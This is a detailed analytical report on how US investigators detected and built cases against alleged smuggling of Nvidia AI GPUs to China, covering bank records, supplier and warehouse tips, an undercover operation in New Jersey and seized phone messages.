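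Hao Global spent at least $60 million on GPUs from a single supplier. Some of its money from China arrived indirectly, including through front companies. To trace those payments, investigators need the front companies' bank records as well as Hao Global's, and each extra account leaves more room for dispute about whose money it was. Such a dispute matters less for Hsu, who has pleaded guilty, than it might for Gong and Yuan. Investigators compared bank records with shipping records, which showed that Hao Global's GPUs had reached China through Singapore and Malaysia.

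In the Florida case, the alleged payments wired from China to the front company, Janford Realtor, were much smaller, at $3.89 million. Gerut (2025) reports in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* that, according to the authorities, the company had never taken part in a property deal. Property sales could explain foreign money in a Florida estate agent's account, but the payments are harder to explain if the company sells no houses and orders Nvidia GPUs.

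The wires probably paid mainly for the A100s, unless the sellers charged a large markup. BIS valued the A100s from Sterling at $7,800 each, so the 400 that allegedly left the country would be worth about $3.1 million. That would leave about $800,000 of the wired money, which probably would not have covered the two later shipments of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s.

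Greg Lui's company, Earthmade, received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024, according to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026). The servers were supposedly staying outside China, so at first sight the payments fit the declared route.

*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes the two companies that paid $176 million as shipping companies. If that is right, the payments are suspicious, because a company that moves servers for a fee doesn't normally buy them. If they were technology companies with data centres, the payments could have come from ordinary sales. Investigators would then have to find out where the companies got the money, and the answer would be in bank records outside the United States.

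Prosecutors allege that in January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and arranged with a co-conspirator to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The Justice Department has not named the manufacturer, though Kovar found mostly Super Micro servers on Earthmade's website. The packing list indicated that the servers contained GPUs that needed a licence for export to China. Lui is accused of giving manufacturers false documents about the users and the destination, but the paperwork for this shipment apparently identified the contents correctly, unlike the papers in Gatekeeper, which disguised the goods.

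The evidence that those servers reached China is a March 2024 email in which a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer there. An admission like that is stronger evidence than any comparison of payers and recipients, but it doesn't show what Lui knew when he exported the servers, because somebody else wrote it about two months after the order. It is unclear how American investigators obtained the email, or whether they already suspected Earthmade when they did.

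Lui and the Florida defendants face money laundering charges as well as export charges. Federal money laundering law covers sending money into the United States to promote certain crimes, including smuggling, even if the money did not come from crime. On that theory the payment from abroad is part of the offence, which may be why both indictments give totals for money received.

In the Super Micro case, the declared buyer seems to have paid for the servers itself. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports the allegation that a single company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and that the payments passed through financial institutions in the Southern District of New York. If the Southeast Asian company ordered, received and paid for the servers, the ALX comparison would have produced no mismatch. Prosecutors may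 mention the New York banks because the payments help justify bringing the case there against people who worked for a California company.

There are fewer payments to trace in the case of Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, because the seller refunded the deposit. The alleged deception was in the buyer's name. In October 2023 English, supposedly acting for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them containing a controlled chip, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*. This order is much larger than the 232-server order CRN described, and the two may be separate orders or stages of the same negotiation. The Justice Department also refers to "criminal complaints" against the three, so the charging document was very likely a complaint rather than an indictment.

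### Reports from banks

As far as the public papers show, agents in these cases used bank records to test suspicions they already had. Banks can also raise suspicions themselves, since American banks must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer's transactions involve a crime. In November 2023, FinCEN and BIS gave banks a code, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, to include in reports about possible evasion of export controls unrelated to Russia, which makes those reports easier to find. BIS uses such reports in its investigations, and the two agencies said that cases involving advanced semiconductors were among their priorities.

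Experience with Russia suggests that banks respond to requests like this. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice* cites a September 2023 FinCEN analysis, which found that banks had reported nearly $1 billion in suspicious activity after alerts about Russian evasion. Some of those transactions may have been lawful.

Banks have difficulty spotting smuggling mainly because they usually don't see the goods. The bank that handled ALX's $1 million could see a payment from China to a small company in California, but not the export records naming the freight forwarders, so it could not have made the comparison agents later made. Banks that finance exports are better placed, because they may receive invoices and shipping papers as security for a loan.

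BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) acknowledges that exporters generally know more than banks about whether export rules cover an item, so it does not expect banks to check every payment for signs of evasion before processing it. For certain cross-border payments, it recommends an immediate check of names and addresses against some of the government's lists of restricted parties. Otherwise, it recommends that banks review transactions afterwards for warning signs, such as a customer who refuses to identify the final user, or a payment that was due from a country of concern but is rerouted through another country at the last minute. If a bank can't resolve its doubts, BIS recommends that it stop dealing with the parties involved. A bank that continues despite knowing of a violation may break the export rules itself.

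This advice covers export controls in general. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) deals specifically with the diversion of AI chips, but it is addressed to industry. FinCEN's *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets*, a list with entries up to June 2026, includes no alert or notice to banks on AI chips. Its latest notice on export controls is from November 2023. FinCEN also issues unpublished advisories, so banks may have received more specific advice in private.

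None of the six investigations is publicly known to have begun with a bank's report. This is weak evidence that none did, because banks must keep these reports secret, even from the customers concerned. Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs* reports that regulators confirmed banks may discuss suspected fraud with a customer as long as they don't reveal that a report exists. Government officials also face restrictions on disclosing them. An agent who started with a bank's report could later subpoena the account records and cite only those in an affidavit.

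The Florida case is perhaps the most likely to have involved a tip from a bank, since a bank could have noticed that a supposed property company was receiving money from China and had no property business. This is a guess based on the pattern of payments, and a supplier or freight company could equally have reported the group. In Lui's case, an FBI official thanked private-sector partners for their help but did not name them, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). They might include a bank, but a server manufacturer or freight company would fit the description just as well.

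## Information from sellers, warehouses and freight companies

A sale inside the United States involves no export filing. When Alan Hao Hsu's company collected Nvidia baseboards from a distribution centre in North Carolina, the government had no export record of them until he tried to send them abroad. The seller already knew the size of the order, the delivery address and who the buyer said would use the GPUs, and it could ask questions before handing anything over. Warehouse staff know less about the buyer, but they can see what is in the boxes and who comes to open them.

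BIS depends on companies to notice some warning signs of smuggling. Its May 2025 guidance to industry lists signs that a supplier is far more likely to see than an agent, such as a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling for the chips. The company can refuse the sale, report it, or do both. If it only refuses, BIS may never hear of the attempt, because a cancelled order does not appear in the Automated Export System. The orders in the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English all failed, so investigators had to learn of them from somebody who had seen the correspondence.

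### An order for 750 servers

English ran a technology distributor in Georgia. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, he signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" when he ordered the 750 servers in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. In it, he declared that the servers were not going to China or any other country under stricter export rules.

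The smaller order in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* was probably part of the same deal. Its purchase order, dated 29 December 2023, was for 232 servers at a total of $61,788,560, or $266,330 each. At that price, the 600 servers with controlled GPUs in the October order would have cost about $160 million, which fits that order's $170 million total well and leaves $10 million for the other 150 servers. In January 2024 English paid the manufacturer more than $20 million, about a third of the December total.

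The order still had to pass a compliance review. English emailed the manufacturer about the review and asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the conversation. The manufacturer replied on 26 January that Zheng's company was in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. It added that US companies faced restrictions on selling to businesses headquartered in China, which was correct for these GPUs. Zheng's company was in Hong Kong and supposedly sold fitness electronics, so it had no obvious role in buying AI servers for Thailand.

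The chip designer, almost certainly Nvidia, also had to vet the order. In early February its staff tried but failed to verify the Thai user. The Department of Justice doesn't explain how they tried, or whether the Thai company denied the order, ignored their questions or could not be found. The manufacturer then put the order on hold and returned the money.

In April 2024, two months after Nvidia had failed to verify his first customer, English approached the same manufacturer on behalf of a second Thai company, again with a signed certificate. Prosecutors say this order was for 500 servers, while CRN says it was for 500 H100s, which would fill only about 63 servers with eight GPUs each. The prosecutors' figure is probably more reliable, since they were summarising their own case. This order also failed, but the reason is not public.

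### Who told BIS about English

BIS received the anonymous email about English's company in early 2024, around the time the first order collapsed, so the sender could plausibly have been an employee of the manufacturer or of Nvidia. The screenshots also support this if they came from the conversation about the compliance review, which the manufacturer's staff could read.

But they may have come from a different conversation. CRN describes emails between English, Zheng and others, to which someone later added Kelly. In the Justice Department's account, English asked the manufacturer to add both Zheng and Kelly. Other people also knew about the plan, and one of them could have contacted BIS. When Zheng warned Kelly in March 2024 not to mention China in a message to possible partners, Kelly answered that other people had already heard similar things.

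Neither the Justice Department nor CRN names either company as having reported the sale. An HSI official praised cooperation with "industry", but that could mean only that the manufacturer handed over its emails and order forms when agents asked for them. The public evidence therefore shows that both companies had doubts about the sale, but not that either reported it.

Officers took Kelly's phone at Newark airport on 13 February 2026, two years after the tip. Five weeks later, on 20 March, prosecutors obtained criminal complaints against all three men in the Northern District of Georgia. Agents may have been gathering other evidence in the meantime, but the phone seems to have supplied the evidence of a crime that the emails lacked. The emails established only that a Hong Kong businessman was involved in the purchase.

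Kelly's phone contained a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". In June 2023, four months before the first order, Kelly wrote that "they" needed more details about English's company, customers and revenue. English replied that he had faked these details weeks earlier. In July, Zheng discussed the market value of the chips in China. His warning in March 2024 that references to China would attract the US government's attention is more damaging. In another message, English asked for written assurance that nothing illegal was going on, which may help his defense.

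### Did Nvidia's checks work?

Nvidia told CRN that the complaint shows its due diligence "works well", since the three men received no GPUs from the company. The evidence supports this well for the first order. The manufacturer had planned a compliance review before English copied in Zheng, and the order needed Nvidia's approval in any case. Nvidia's staff would probably have found that they could not verify the Thai user even if Zheng's name had never come up.

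However, the checks came late. The manufacturer had English's false certificate from October and still accepted more than $20 million from him in January. Judging a screening process by an order it stopped is also hard, because the orders it let through matter most. Prosecutors allege that Nvidia GPUs reached China through the far larger orders in the Super Micro case.

In May 2026 Nvidia went further, telling Hawkins and Lindberg in *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* that its diligence had "led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers", a reference to the same case. That would be true if Nvidia or one of its employees sent the anonymous email, or if the manufacturer sent it because of Nvidia's doubts. Nvidia hasn't said that either happened, and a compliance department that wanted credit for reporting a customer would normally sign its name. Until there is evidence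 of who wrote to BIS, the fairer conclusion is that Nvidia helped to stop a sale and that somebody, perhaps from outside the company, started the investigation.

### The logistics company's representative

In Operation Gatekeeper, BIS agents had a source who could see the goods, a representative of a US logistics company that received, stored and repacked freight for a logistics company in China. The Chinese company's orders usually gave only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets and left out their contents, which such paperwork would normally describe.

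Whenever a shipment arrived, the Chinese client sent "engineers" to test and inspect it. The representative had watched them do this at least once and saw that everything in the shipment bore Nvidia's name. The representative took photographs and gave them to agents, including some showing an opened box of what agents believed were controlled baseboards and engineers working on at least four pallets. The representative also provided delivery orders and details identifying the engineers. In the Department of Justice complaint against Benlin Yuan, BIS agent Tyler Fox says the Chinese client had sent those details to the logistics company, presumably so that the warehouse would let the engineers in. Agents used the details to identify three engineers, all Chinese nationals.

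In an interview on Saturday, 10 May 2025, the representative told agents that 14 pallets were in the company's New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. Two engineers were due to inspect the pallets on Monday. The pallets would then go to a shipping company in New York, like every earlier shipment for this client. Agents had one day to prepare, and they arrived on Monday and removed the goods the next day. They could not have learned of the shipment this early from export filings, because an exporter doesn't have to file until the goods are about to leave.

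The representative also helped to connect the warehouse to Hsu. Shipping records showed that GPUs Hsu's Houston company had collected from its supplier in March 2025 arrived the next day at the logistics company's warehouse in New York. The representative said the GPUs had come there at the request of the Chinese client.

This evidence had limits. The logistics company handled only the American part of the journey, so its representative could describe the trip to the New York shipping company but had no export papers for the rest. The photographs gave agents good reason to believe that the baseboards were controlled, but the agents still had to examine the goods. In the public affidavits, the representative describes the engineers' work as testing and inspection, but an undercover agent saw them covering up Nvidia's labels.

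It is unclear whether the representative approached the agents or the agents approached the representative. In the Department of Justice complaint against Fanyue Gong, the agent Christopher O'Neill writes only that agents "received information" about the pallets around 10 May, and Fox uses almost the same words. The information probably came from the representative, because the interview took place on that date and covered the same pallets, but "received" could describe an unexpected phone call or the answer to an agent's question.

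Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that a person had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart", though the publication's reporter wrote that it was unclear who had tipped off the agents. BIS could plausibly have reached the logistics company without a tip, by following Hsu's March shipment through carriers' records after the Atlanta detention. Fox states that law enforcement approached the Yuan employee who became a cooperating witness, but does not say whether it also approached the representative.

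Other companies in the freight business gave investigators less useful information. In June 2025, warehouse staff told BIS that they handled only imports. They may have been lying, or they may not have known what the pallet of A100s was for.

### The sales that went through

Lenovo, which has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, sold Hsu at least $60 million worth of GPUs. His two known orders total $66.4 million, so the prosecutors' minimum of $60 million would cover most of their combined value.

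Lenovo's compliance team asked who would use the GPUs. For the first order, Hsu named a user in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. For the second order, which was five times as large, he named an AI company in Thailand. The deposit for that order came indirectly from Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company behind the $1.5 million payment to Hsu. Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount on 17 January 2025, two days after that payment. Lenovo could see Hsu's payment but probably not the one from Hong Kong.

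Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances. Hsu's guilty plea supports the claim of false assurances, and nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo joined the scheme. "Domestic" is a less convincing description of the second order. Lenovo delivered the goods inside the United States, but Hsu had told it that the user was in Thailand, so it had reason to expect an export and to check the Thai company. It is not publicly known whether Lenovo checked the company.

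Hsu's company was still able to arrange another collection from the supplier's distribution centre on 14 March, after the Atlanta detention. Lenovo may not have known about the detention, or agents may have known about the March collection and wanted it to go ahead so that they could see where the GPUs went. Lenovo says it has fully cooperated with the authorities but gives no dates. If BIS did not warn Lenovo, the later sale resulted partly from how the government shares information, and not only from weak screening by the seller.

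The clearest known difference between Hsu's orders and English's is that Nvidia tried to verify the final user itself in English's case. Nobody has reported a similar check on the companies Hsu named. Nvidia told The Wire China that it sells mainly to well-known partners, who work with it to make sure that sales follow the rules. Grunewald pointed out that even if Nvidia investigates its own customers perfectly, it still depends on a server maker to investigate the next buyer.

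### Why a seller might not ask

Sellers have an obvious financial reason not to refuse orders. A server maker that turns down an order like Hsu's second one loses $55.6 million in revenue, and may suspect that a competitor will take it. Prosecutors allege that Super Micro twice paused and then resumed shipments to the Southeast Asian company. Hawkins and Lindberg report that this company was at one point Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer.

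Sellers also have a legal reason to ask few questions. A company breaks the export rules if it sells controlled goods knowing that a violation will follow. BIS treats awareness that a violation is highly probable as knowledge, and can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided the facts. A seller that sees no warning signs can generally rely on what its customer tells it, but an awkward answer to a compliance question may be a warning sign that the seller has to investigate. A seller that asks very little keeps the sale and has a signed certificate to produce if the customer turns out to be a smuggler. BIS tells companies not to deliberately avoid information, but it is hard to prove that someone chose not to ask.

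Penalties create the opposite incentive. BIS can fine an exporter up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, even if the exporter didn't know it was illegal. This is less of a threat to a seller whose customer collects the goods inside the United States, because the customer is then usually the exporter. Investors' reactions may be a stronger threat. Based on prices reported by CRN, Super Micro's shares fell by about 27 per cent in the days after prosecutors announced charges against its co-founder and then against English's group. Most of the fall probably reflects the first case, which was far larger and involved a senior executive. A shareholder lawsuit accused the company of failing to disclose weaknesses in its compliance controls.

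Resellers also depend on their suppliers' goodwill. English wrote in the WhatsApp group that the GPUs were "like gold" and that he could not risk losing his partnership with the manufacturer. If the allegations are true, that fear did not stop him, but his message suggests that the threat of being cut off has some influence on smaller dealers.

### Tips and rewards

BIS accepts reports of suspected violations through a telephone line and an online form, and its agents visit companies to explain the rules and ask about unusual orders. In April 2023 it also offered companies an incentive to report others. When a company's tip leads to enforcement action against someone else, BIS can count this in the company's favour if the company later faces a penalty itself. The offer is most useful to large exporters that expect to make occasional mistakes. It does little for a warehouse worker, or for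 a sales employee who thinks the company is ignoring a problem.

As of early 2026, BIS had no reward scheme for whistleblowers. Grunewald told The Wire China that BIS should ideally be able to give them a percentage of the penalty. He also pointed to a bipartisan 2025 bill that would strengthen their incentives, most likely the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced that April. There is no confirmation that Congress had passed it by December 2026.

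FinCEN runs the closest existing whistleblower program, which covers economic sanctions and banks' duties to prevent money laundering. BIS has told potential informants that some tips about export violations may qualify. But an employee who knows only that a customer signed a false end-user certificate may have no sanctions or banking violation to report.

A reward might have encouraged more people to come forward in these cases. But a reward based on a share of penalties can pay less for reports made before the goods leave, which is presumably when the government would prefer to hear about a smuggling attempt. The person who reported English's company did so around the time that English's first order collapsed. Because the sale failed, there might be very little penalty money to share, whereas there might have been a large penalty if English had received the servers.

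Handling more tips would also require more investigators. The Wire China reported a steady exodus of BIS staff since the start of 2025, and charges came two years after the tip about English. In New Jersey, agents acted within two days, but they were already working on the case and knew that the pallets would soon be gone.

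## The undercover operation in New Jersey

An undercover BIS agent went into the New Jersey warehouse on Monday, 12 May 2025. The logistics company's representative had told investigators when the "engineers" would arrive, so the agent knew whom to expect, and he could talk to them in Mandarin. BIS agents Tyler Fox and Christopher O'Neill later described under oath what followed, Fox in the Department of Justice complaint against Benlin Yuan and O'Neill in the one against Fanyue Gong. This is by far the best-documented undercover operation in an AI chip case.

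### An hour in Secaucus

The agent spent about an hour at the warehouse, which was in Secaucus, a few miles west of Manhattan. Two men were opening boxes of Nvidia baseboards and sticking preprinted labels over Nvidia's product codes. The labels had new barcodes and the name "SANDKYAN".

The agent asked one of the men what they were doing. The man said they had to cover all the original Nvidia labels for "export purposes". The agent said he had thought they were engineers checking that the products worked. The man said the products had no problems. When the agent asked about the problems with exporting them, the man said they should not discuss those.

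The man's answers connected the false labels to an export, which the labels alone could not do, and contradicted the story that the men came to test the goods. But he was a hired worker and did not mention China, so his answers are weak evidence of what the owners intended.

The agent returned the next day with a colleague. All the pallets from Monday now had SANDKYAN labels, and somebody had put new tape over the boxes' anti-tampering tape. More pallets had arrived, some containing servers. The agents moved the goods to a government-controlled warehouse. Gong seems not to have known, since at 10:44 that evening he told two workers in a group chat to continue the next day.

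### The $1 million offer

The people expecting the goods in New York concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. Neither affidavit suggests that investigators had planned this, and The Wire China reports only that they went along with it. The mistake was very useful to investigators. When BIS detained Alan Hao Hsu's shipment in Atlanta, he found out and changed his route, but this time the owners went looking for the goods. Neither affidavit mentions a call to the police. Instead, the owners asked one of the workers to check whether the warehouse had surveillance footage and to get the driver's details and the licence plate of the vehicle that had taken the servers.

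On 20 May the logistics company's representative gave the agent the contact details of a Mandarin speaker connected to Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company that had paid Hsu. The agent and the Mandarin speaker began exchanging encrypted messages, and the agent asked about the legal demand letter a Colorado company had sent to the warehouse's owner. The Mandarin speaker confirmed he had asked "his lawyer" to send it, and said he would tell the lawyer to stand down.

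He then offered to pay for the goods. They settled on $1 million, about 3 per cent of the goods' value, to be wired to a Houston bank account that the government had set up. The man said a company in the United States would make the payment, and asked the agent for a fictitious invoice to justify it. He also insisted that his side inspect the goods before paying. The agent asked who would be coming, and on 23 May the man sent six names.

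The invoice is harder to explain innocently than the ransom. An honest owner might pay a thief to get $30 million of equipment back quickly, but would have no obvious need to disguise the payment as an ordinary purchase.

### The inspection and the trucks

The inspection took place on Tuesday, 27 May. Fox writes that the undercover agent and several colleagues watched it, while The Wire China reports that investigators watched on surveillance cameras, and both may be true. The six inspectors opened every box and counted the contents. They carried instructions in English and Mandarin, with photographs of Nvidia labels and of Nvidia baseboards with SANDKYAN labels on them. Anyone who read the instructions would have known that the SANDKYAN products were really Nvidia's.

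Afterwards the man from the negotiations sent screenshots showing that he had authorised the wire transfer. The agent confirmed that the money had arrived, but said it was too late in the day to load the cargo. It is not clear what the government did with the $1 million. The Department of Justice later announced that authorities had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash over the whole investigation, a total that may include the $1 million.

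Three semi-trucks came for the goods the next morning. BIS agents also arrived, openly detained all the goods and moved them to a government storage facility. A man who had been outside the warehouse on both days told one of the agents that he was the Colorado company's attorney and handed over a business card from a law firm based in China.

Accounts of the operation give two dates for when the government took the equipment. Fox uses "detained" for both 13 May and 28 May, and Covering Katy News, a local news site in Texas, reported that agents "seized" the equipment on 13 May. The government had the equipment from 13 May, but the owners didn't know this until 28 May.

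### What BIS detained

BIS valued the detained goods at about $30.3 million. Fox itemises them and quotes the inventory that the inspectors carried. He doesn't compare the two lists, but they are consistent with each other.

| Inspectors' inventory | BIS's list |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards with eight GPUs each |
| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards with eight GPUs each; 23 Nvidia baseboards of unknown model |
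| 14 cards | 14 boxes of H200s, ten to a box |
| 2 whole servers, 29 motherboards | 6 Super Micro SuperServers; 25 Super Micro A+ servers with A100 baseboards |

The H200 baseboards held 728 GPUs and would account for roughly $17 million of the total at the average price in Hsu's second order, about $185,000 a baseboard.

The second row may help identify 23 baseboards that BIS agents could not identify because of the altered labels. Together with the 20 known A100 baseboards, they make 43, the number of A100 modules on the inspectors' inventory, so the 23 were probably A100 baseboards too. Both lists also include 31 servers, though the owners seem to have counted most of them as motherboards.

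The number of separate H200s is less certain. Fourteen boxes of ten would make 140, but the invoice that agents found on one pallet was for 100. A document that the alleged conspirators shared on 6 June also mentions 100 H200 cards, which it says belonged to another owner. The document also says the group had no way to explain to BIS how it had bought these cards or the 29 motherboards. If the cards did belong to another owner, the warehouse was relabelling goods for more than one customer.

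### What two weeks of waiting added

If BIS had announced the detention on 13 May, it would have had only the GPUs, the false labels, the worker's answers and, if the owners had still risked sending one, a demand letter from a Colorado company. By waiting, the agents got the owners to supply much of the missing evidence.

The man who negotiated the ransom admitted that he was behind the demand letter, and his admission tied the Colorado company to people connected to Fortune Global. The inventory showed that his side knew what was under the SANDKYAN labels, including the number of baseboards, so they would have difficulty arguing later that they had ordered adapters.

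The wire transfer gave investigators a payment to trace, and the receiving bank's records should identify the sender's account. Fox does not name the company that sent the money or confirm that it was American, as the negotiator had promised it would be. The company may have known nothing about GPUs, especially if it really needed a false invoice for its books. The warehouse was in New Jersey and Yuan's company is in Virginia, but the choice of a Houston account may have helped prosecutors bring the case in Texas. They can generally bring a conspiracy case in any district where one of the conspirators acted to further it.

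The six names were probably the operation's most valuable result. Agents identified at least four of the inspectors as employees of Yuan's company, which had not appeared in the warehouse's paperwork. The list may also have led them to the employee who later reported the 85 A100s in Sterling. Fox doesn't say when agents first approached him, but the employee was passing information to BIS within five days of the agent receiving the names. If the list led agents to him, the operation also led to the second detention.

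Fox alleges that Yuan joined the conspiracy on about 21 May, when he began to organise the inspection. The government had already held the goods for eight days, so the GPUs he was helping to recover could no longer leave the country. That is not in itself a defence, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003) that a conspiracy does not end just because the police have secretly made its goal impossible. The defendants in that case had come to collect a truckload of drugs that the police had already seized.

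It is harder to establish what Yuan knew. Fox does not describe any contact between Yuan and the undercover agent, and a manager could send staff to count servers for a business partner without knowing where the servers were going. To show what Yuan knew, prosecutors depend on his messages, including his reply of "Alright" when a member of a group chat asked him to keep the inspectors from mentioning China.

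Yuan could also argue entrapment, which requires that the government induced a crime the defendant was not already inclined to commit. According to Fox, the other side offered the payment and demanded the inspection, and Yuan's colleagues brought him in. If the messages confirm this account, the argument looks weak.

### Undercover purchases and sales

The public record shows no undercover purchase or sale of GPUs in any of the six investigations. The agent in New Jersey came closest by agreeing to return goods to people who already considered them theirs, but he didn't buy GPUs or supply new ones. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) mentions no undercover purchase or sale in the Florida case, the Super Micro case or the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. EconoTimes mentions none in its overview of five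 prosecutions, which include the Houston case.

This evidence is stronger for the cases with public complaints than for those with only indictments, because an agent who had bought GPUs from a suspect would have had good reason to mention the purchase in the affidavit supporting the complaint.

Undercover deals are an established method in other export cases. In 2013 Ming Suan Zhang, a Chinese citizen, pleaded guilty in Brooklyn to trying to export aerospace-grade carbon fibre after dealing with an undercover agent who posed as a supplier. The method is harder to use than in a drug case, where the sale itself is a crime. Americans can lawfully sell H100s to each other, so an agent who simply bought some from a dealer in California would have no evidence of smuggling. The agent would have to pose as a buyer in China and get the dealer to agree to export without a licence, or pose as a seller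 and get the customer to reveal that the GPUs were going to China.

Investigators might have been able to use Kelly's March 2024 draft pitch to possible partners for an undercover operation, with an agent posing as an interested partner. But they seem to have found the pitch only after officers took his phone in 2026.

### Why the method needs a lead and goods within reach

The undercover agent in Secaucus had an address, a date and a description of the visitors, all from a representative who worked with the warehouse. Without that information, BIS would have had little reason to choose this building over any other warehouse around New York. A week later, the representative also kept the ruse going by putting the negotiator in touch with the agent. The undercover work made the investigation much stronger but could not have started it.

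The ransom also depended on the agents having the GPUs. The owners negotiated, sent inspectors and wired $1 million because they believed the agent could return the goods. BIS could arrange the ransom only because the pallets were still in New Jersey and had not reached Hong Kong.

Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but this scheme ran through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active. An undercover agent in the United States would have seen less of most of the other alleged schemes. In the Super Micro case, for example, an agent in an American warehouse might have seen only correctly labelled servers leaving for a declared customer. Prosecutors allege that some of them later travelled to China in unmarked boxes, but someone had to look in Southeast Asia to discover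 this, and BIS officials there need the host government's cooperation and cannot simply seize the servers.

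## Seized phones, cooperating witnesses and guilty pleas

To convict someone of an unlicensed export, prosecutors must prove what that person knew. The Export Control Reform Act, under which they charged Benlin Yuan, makes a violation a crime only if it is willful. Courts generally take this to mean that defendants must have known their conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which rule they were breaking. The smuggling statute in Fanyue Gong's case covers people who help hide or move goods before export, but only if they knew the export would be illegal.

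Goods and invoices seldom prove who knew about a smuggling scheme. A relabelled baseboard can show a jury that somebody was hiding something, but not which of the people who bought, stored, relabelled and counted the baseboards knew why. To prove who knew, prosecutors rely on the defendants' messages and on people who took part.

### The phones of Geng, Yang and Kelly

Agents searched the office of ALX Solutions in the same week that they arrested Shiwei Yang and Chuan Geng surrendered. They also seized both defendants' phones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the two had exchanged messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US export law. The messages would fill the largest gap in the case, since ALX's export records stopped at freight forwarders in Southeast Asia and the payments only suggested where the buyers were.

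The announcement summarises the messages without quoting them, so it is unclear whether Geng and Yang wrote about evading the law or prosecutors inferred that purpose from a discussion of the route. Messages about the route alone would show that the defendants knew the destination, but not necessarily that they knew they needed a licence.

Agents normally need a warrant to search an office or, under *Riley v. California* (2014), the contents of a phone they seize during an arrest. To get one, they must already have evidence that a crime has probably taken place. In the ALX case, that evidence was probably the customs check, the export records and the payments from Hong Kong and China. Agents got the phones at the end of the investigation, so the phones can't have started it.

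Border officers have more freedom to search phones. They took Matthew Kelly's phone when he landed at Newark. Federal courts disagree about how much suspicion officers need before they copy and analyse a traveller's phone. Prosecutors charged Kelly in Georgia, where federal judges must follow the Eleventh Circuit, which held in *United States v. Touset* (2018) that officers need no suspicion.

The most damaging known message from Kelly is the pitch to possible partners that he drafted in March 2024. According to the Department of Justice, he wrote that he had a few customers in China, "but it's a banned country for distribution", and that each order made millions of dollars in profit. Neither of the group's known orders went through, so Kelly could say that he was exaggerating to attract partners, but that would explain the claim about profits better than the remark about the ban.

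In an earlier message, from July 2023, Stanley Yi Zheng wrote to the group about the chips' market value in China. The Department of Justice concludes from this that all three men knew the chips were going there. The message is fair evidence of what Zheng had in mind, but it is weaker evidence against Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who received it, because people can discuss a product's price in a country without planning to sell it there.

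### "Stick labels in warehouses"

At 1:13 a.m. on 2 April 2025, Gong added a new worker to a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". The Department of Justice complaint against Gong calls this worker Engineer-1. A minute later, Gong asked everyone who was free to come and stick labels in two days' time, and another member then posted the address of the Secaucus warehouse. Engineer-1 is the man who told the undercover agent in Secaucus, six weeks after joining the chat, that the labels were for export.

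On 29 April Gong told the group to continue at the same address and said there would be 60 units. BIS agent Christopher O'Neill takes "units" to mean baseboards, which would make 480 GPUs at eight per baseboard. That evening a member reported that all 60 were finished. The next day Gong corrected the number of a three-pallet shipment. A user called "4.32" had meanwhile asked for a GPU's measurements, explaining that one label had to cover the barcode and another Nvidia's trademark.

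Prosecutors say the workers were supposedly there to test and inspect the goods. Nothing O'Neill quotes from the chat concerns testing, and the group's name alone makes that explanation hard to believe. In the messages, Gong also calls the workers together and tells them where to go.

The messages are weaker evidence of what Gong knew. O'Neill has not identified 4.32, who gave the instruction to cover the trademark. Gong's quoted messages are about times, places and quantities, and none of the quoted messages from this chat mentions a destination or a licence.

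A second chat helps to fill that gap. On 16 May, three days after BIS had removed the goods, 4.32 offered to add Engineer-1 to the "client group chat". The group's name combined Fortune Global's name with the words "New York Equipment Label Changing Service". Fortune Global is the Hong Kong logistics company, and Gong was a member of the group. If he read its name, he knew that the company wanted equipment in New York relabelled, and a jury could infer that he expected the equipment to go to Hong Kong. Gong has pleaded not guilty.

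O'Neill doesn't explain how agents obtained the chats, but Engineer-1's phone is the most likely source. Engineer-1 was in both chats, and the first message O'Neill quotes from the labelling chat came a minute after Gong added him.

### What to tell BIS

The messages in the Department of Justice complaint against Yuan are mostly about what to do once the authorities had the equipment. On 28 May, when BIS agents openly detained it, one member of the group that had arranged the inspection told the others to dissolve the chat and delete everyone. At least one copy of the chat survived, because BIS agent Tyler Fox quotes it at length. He doesn't say whose copy it was, and the complaint doesn't mention a seized phone.

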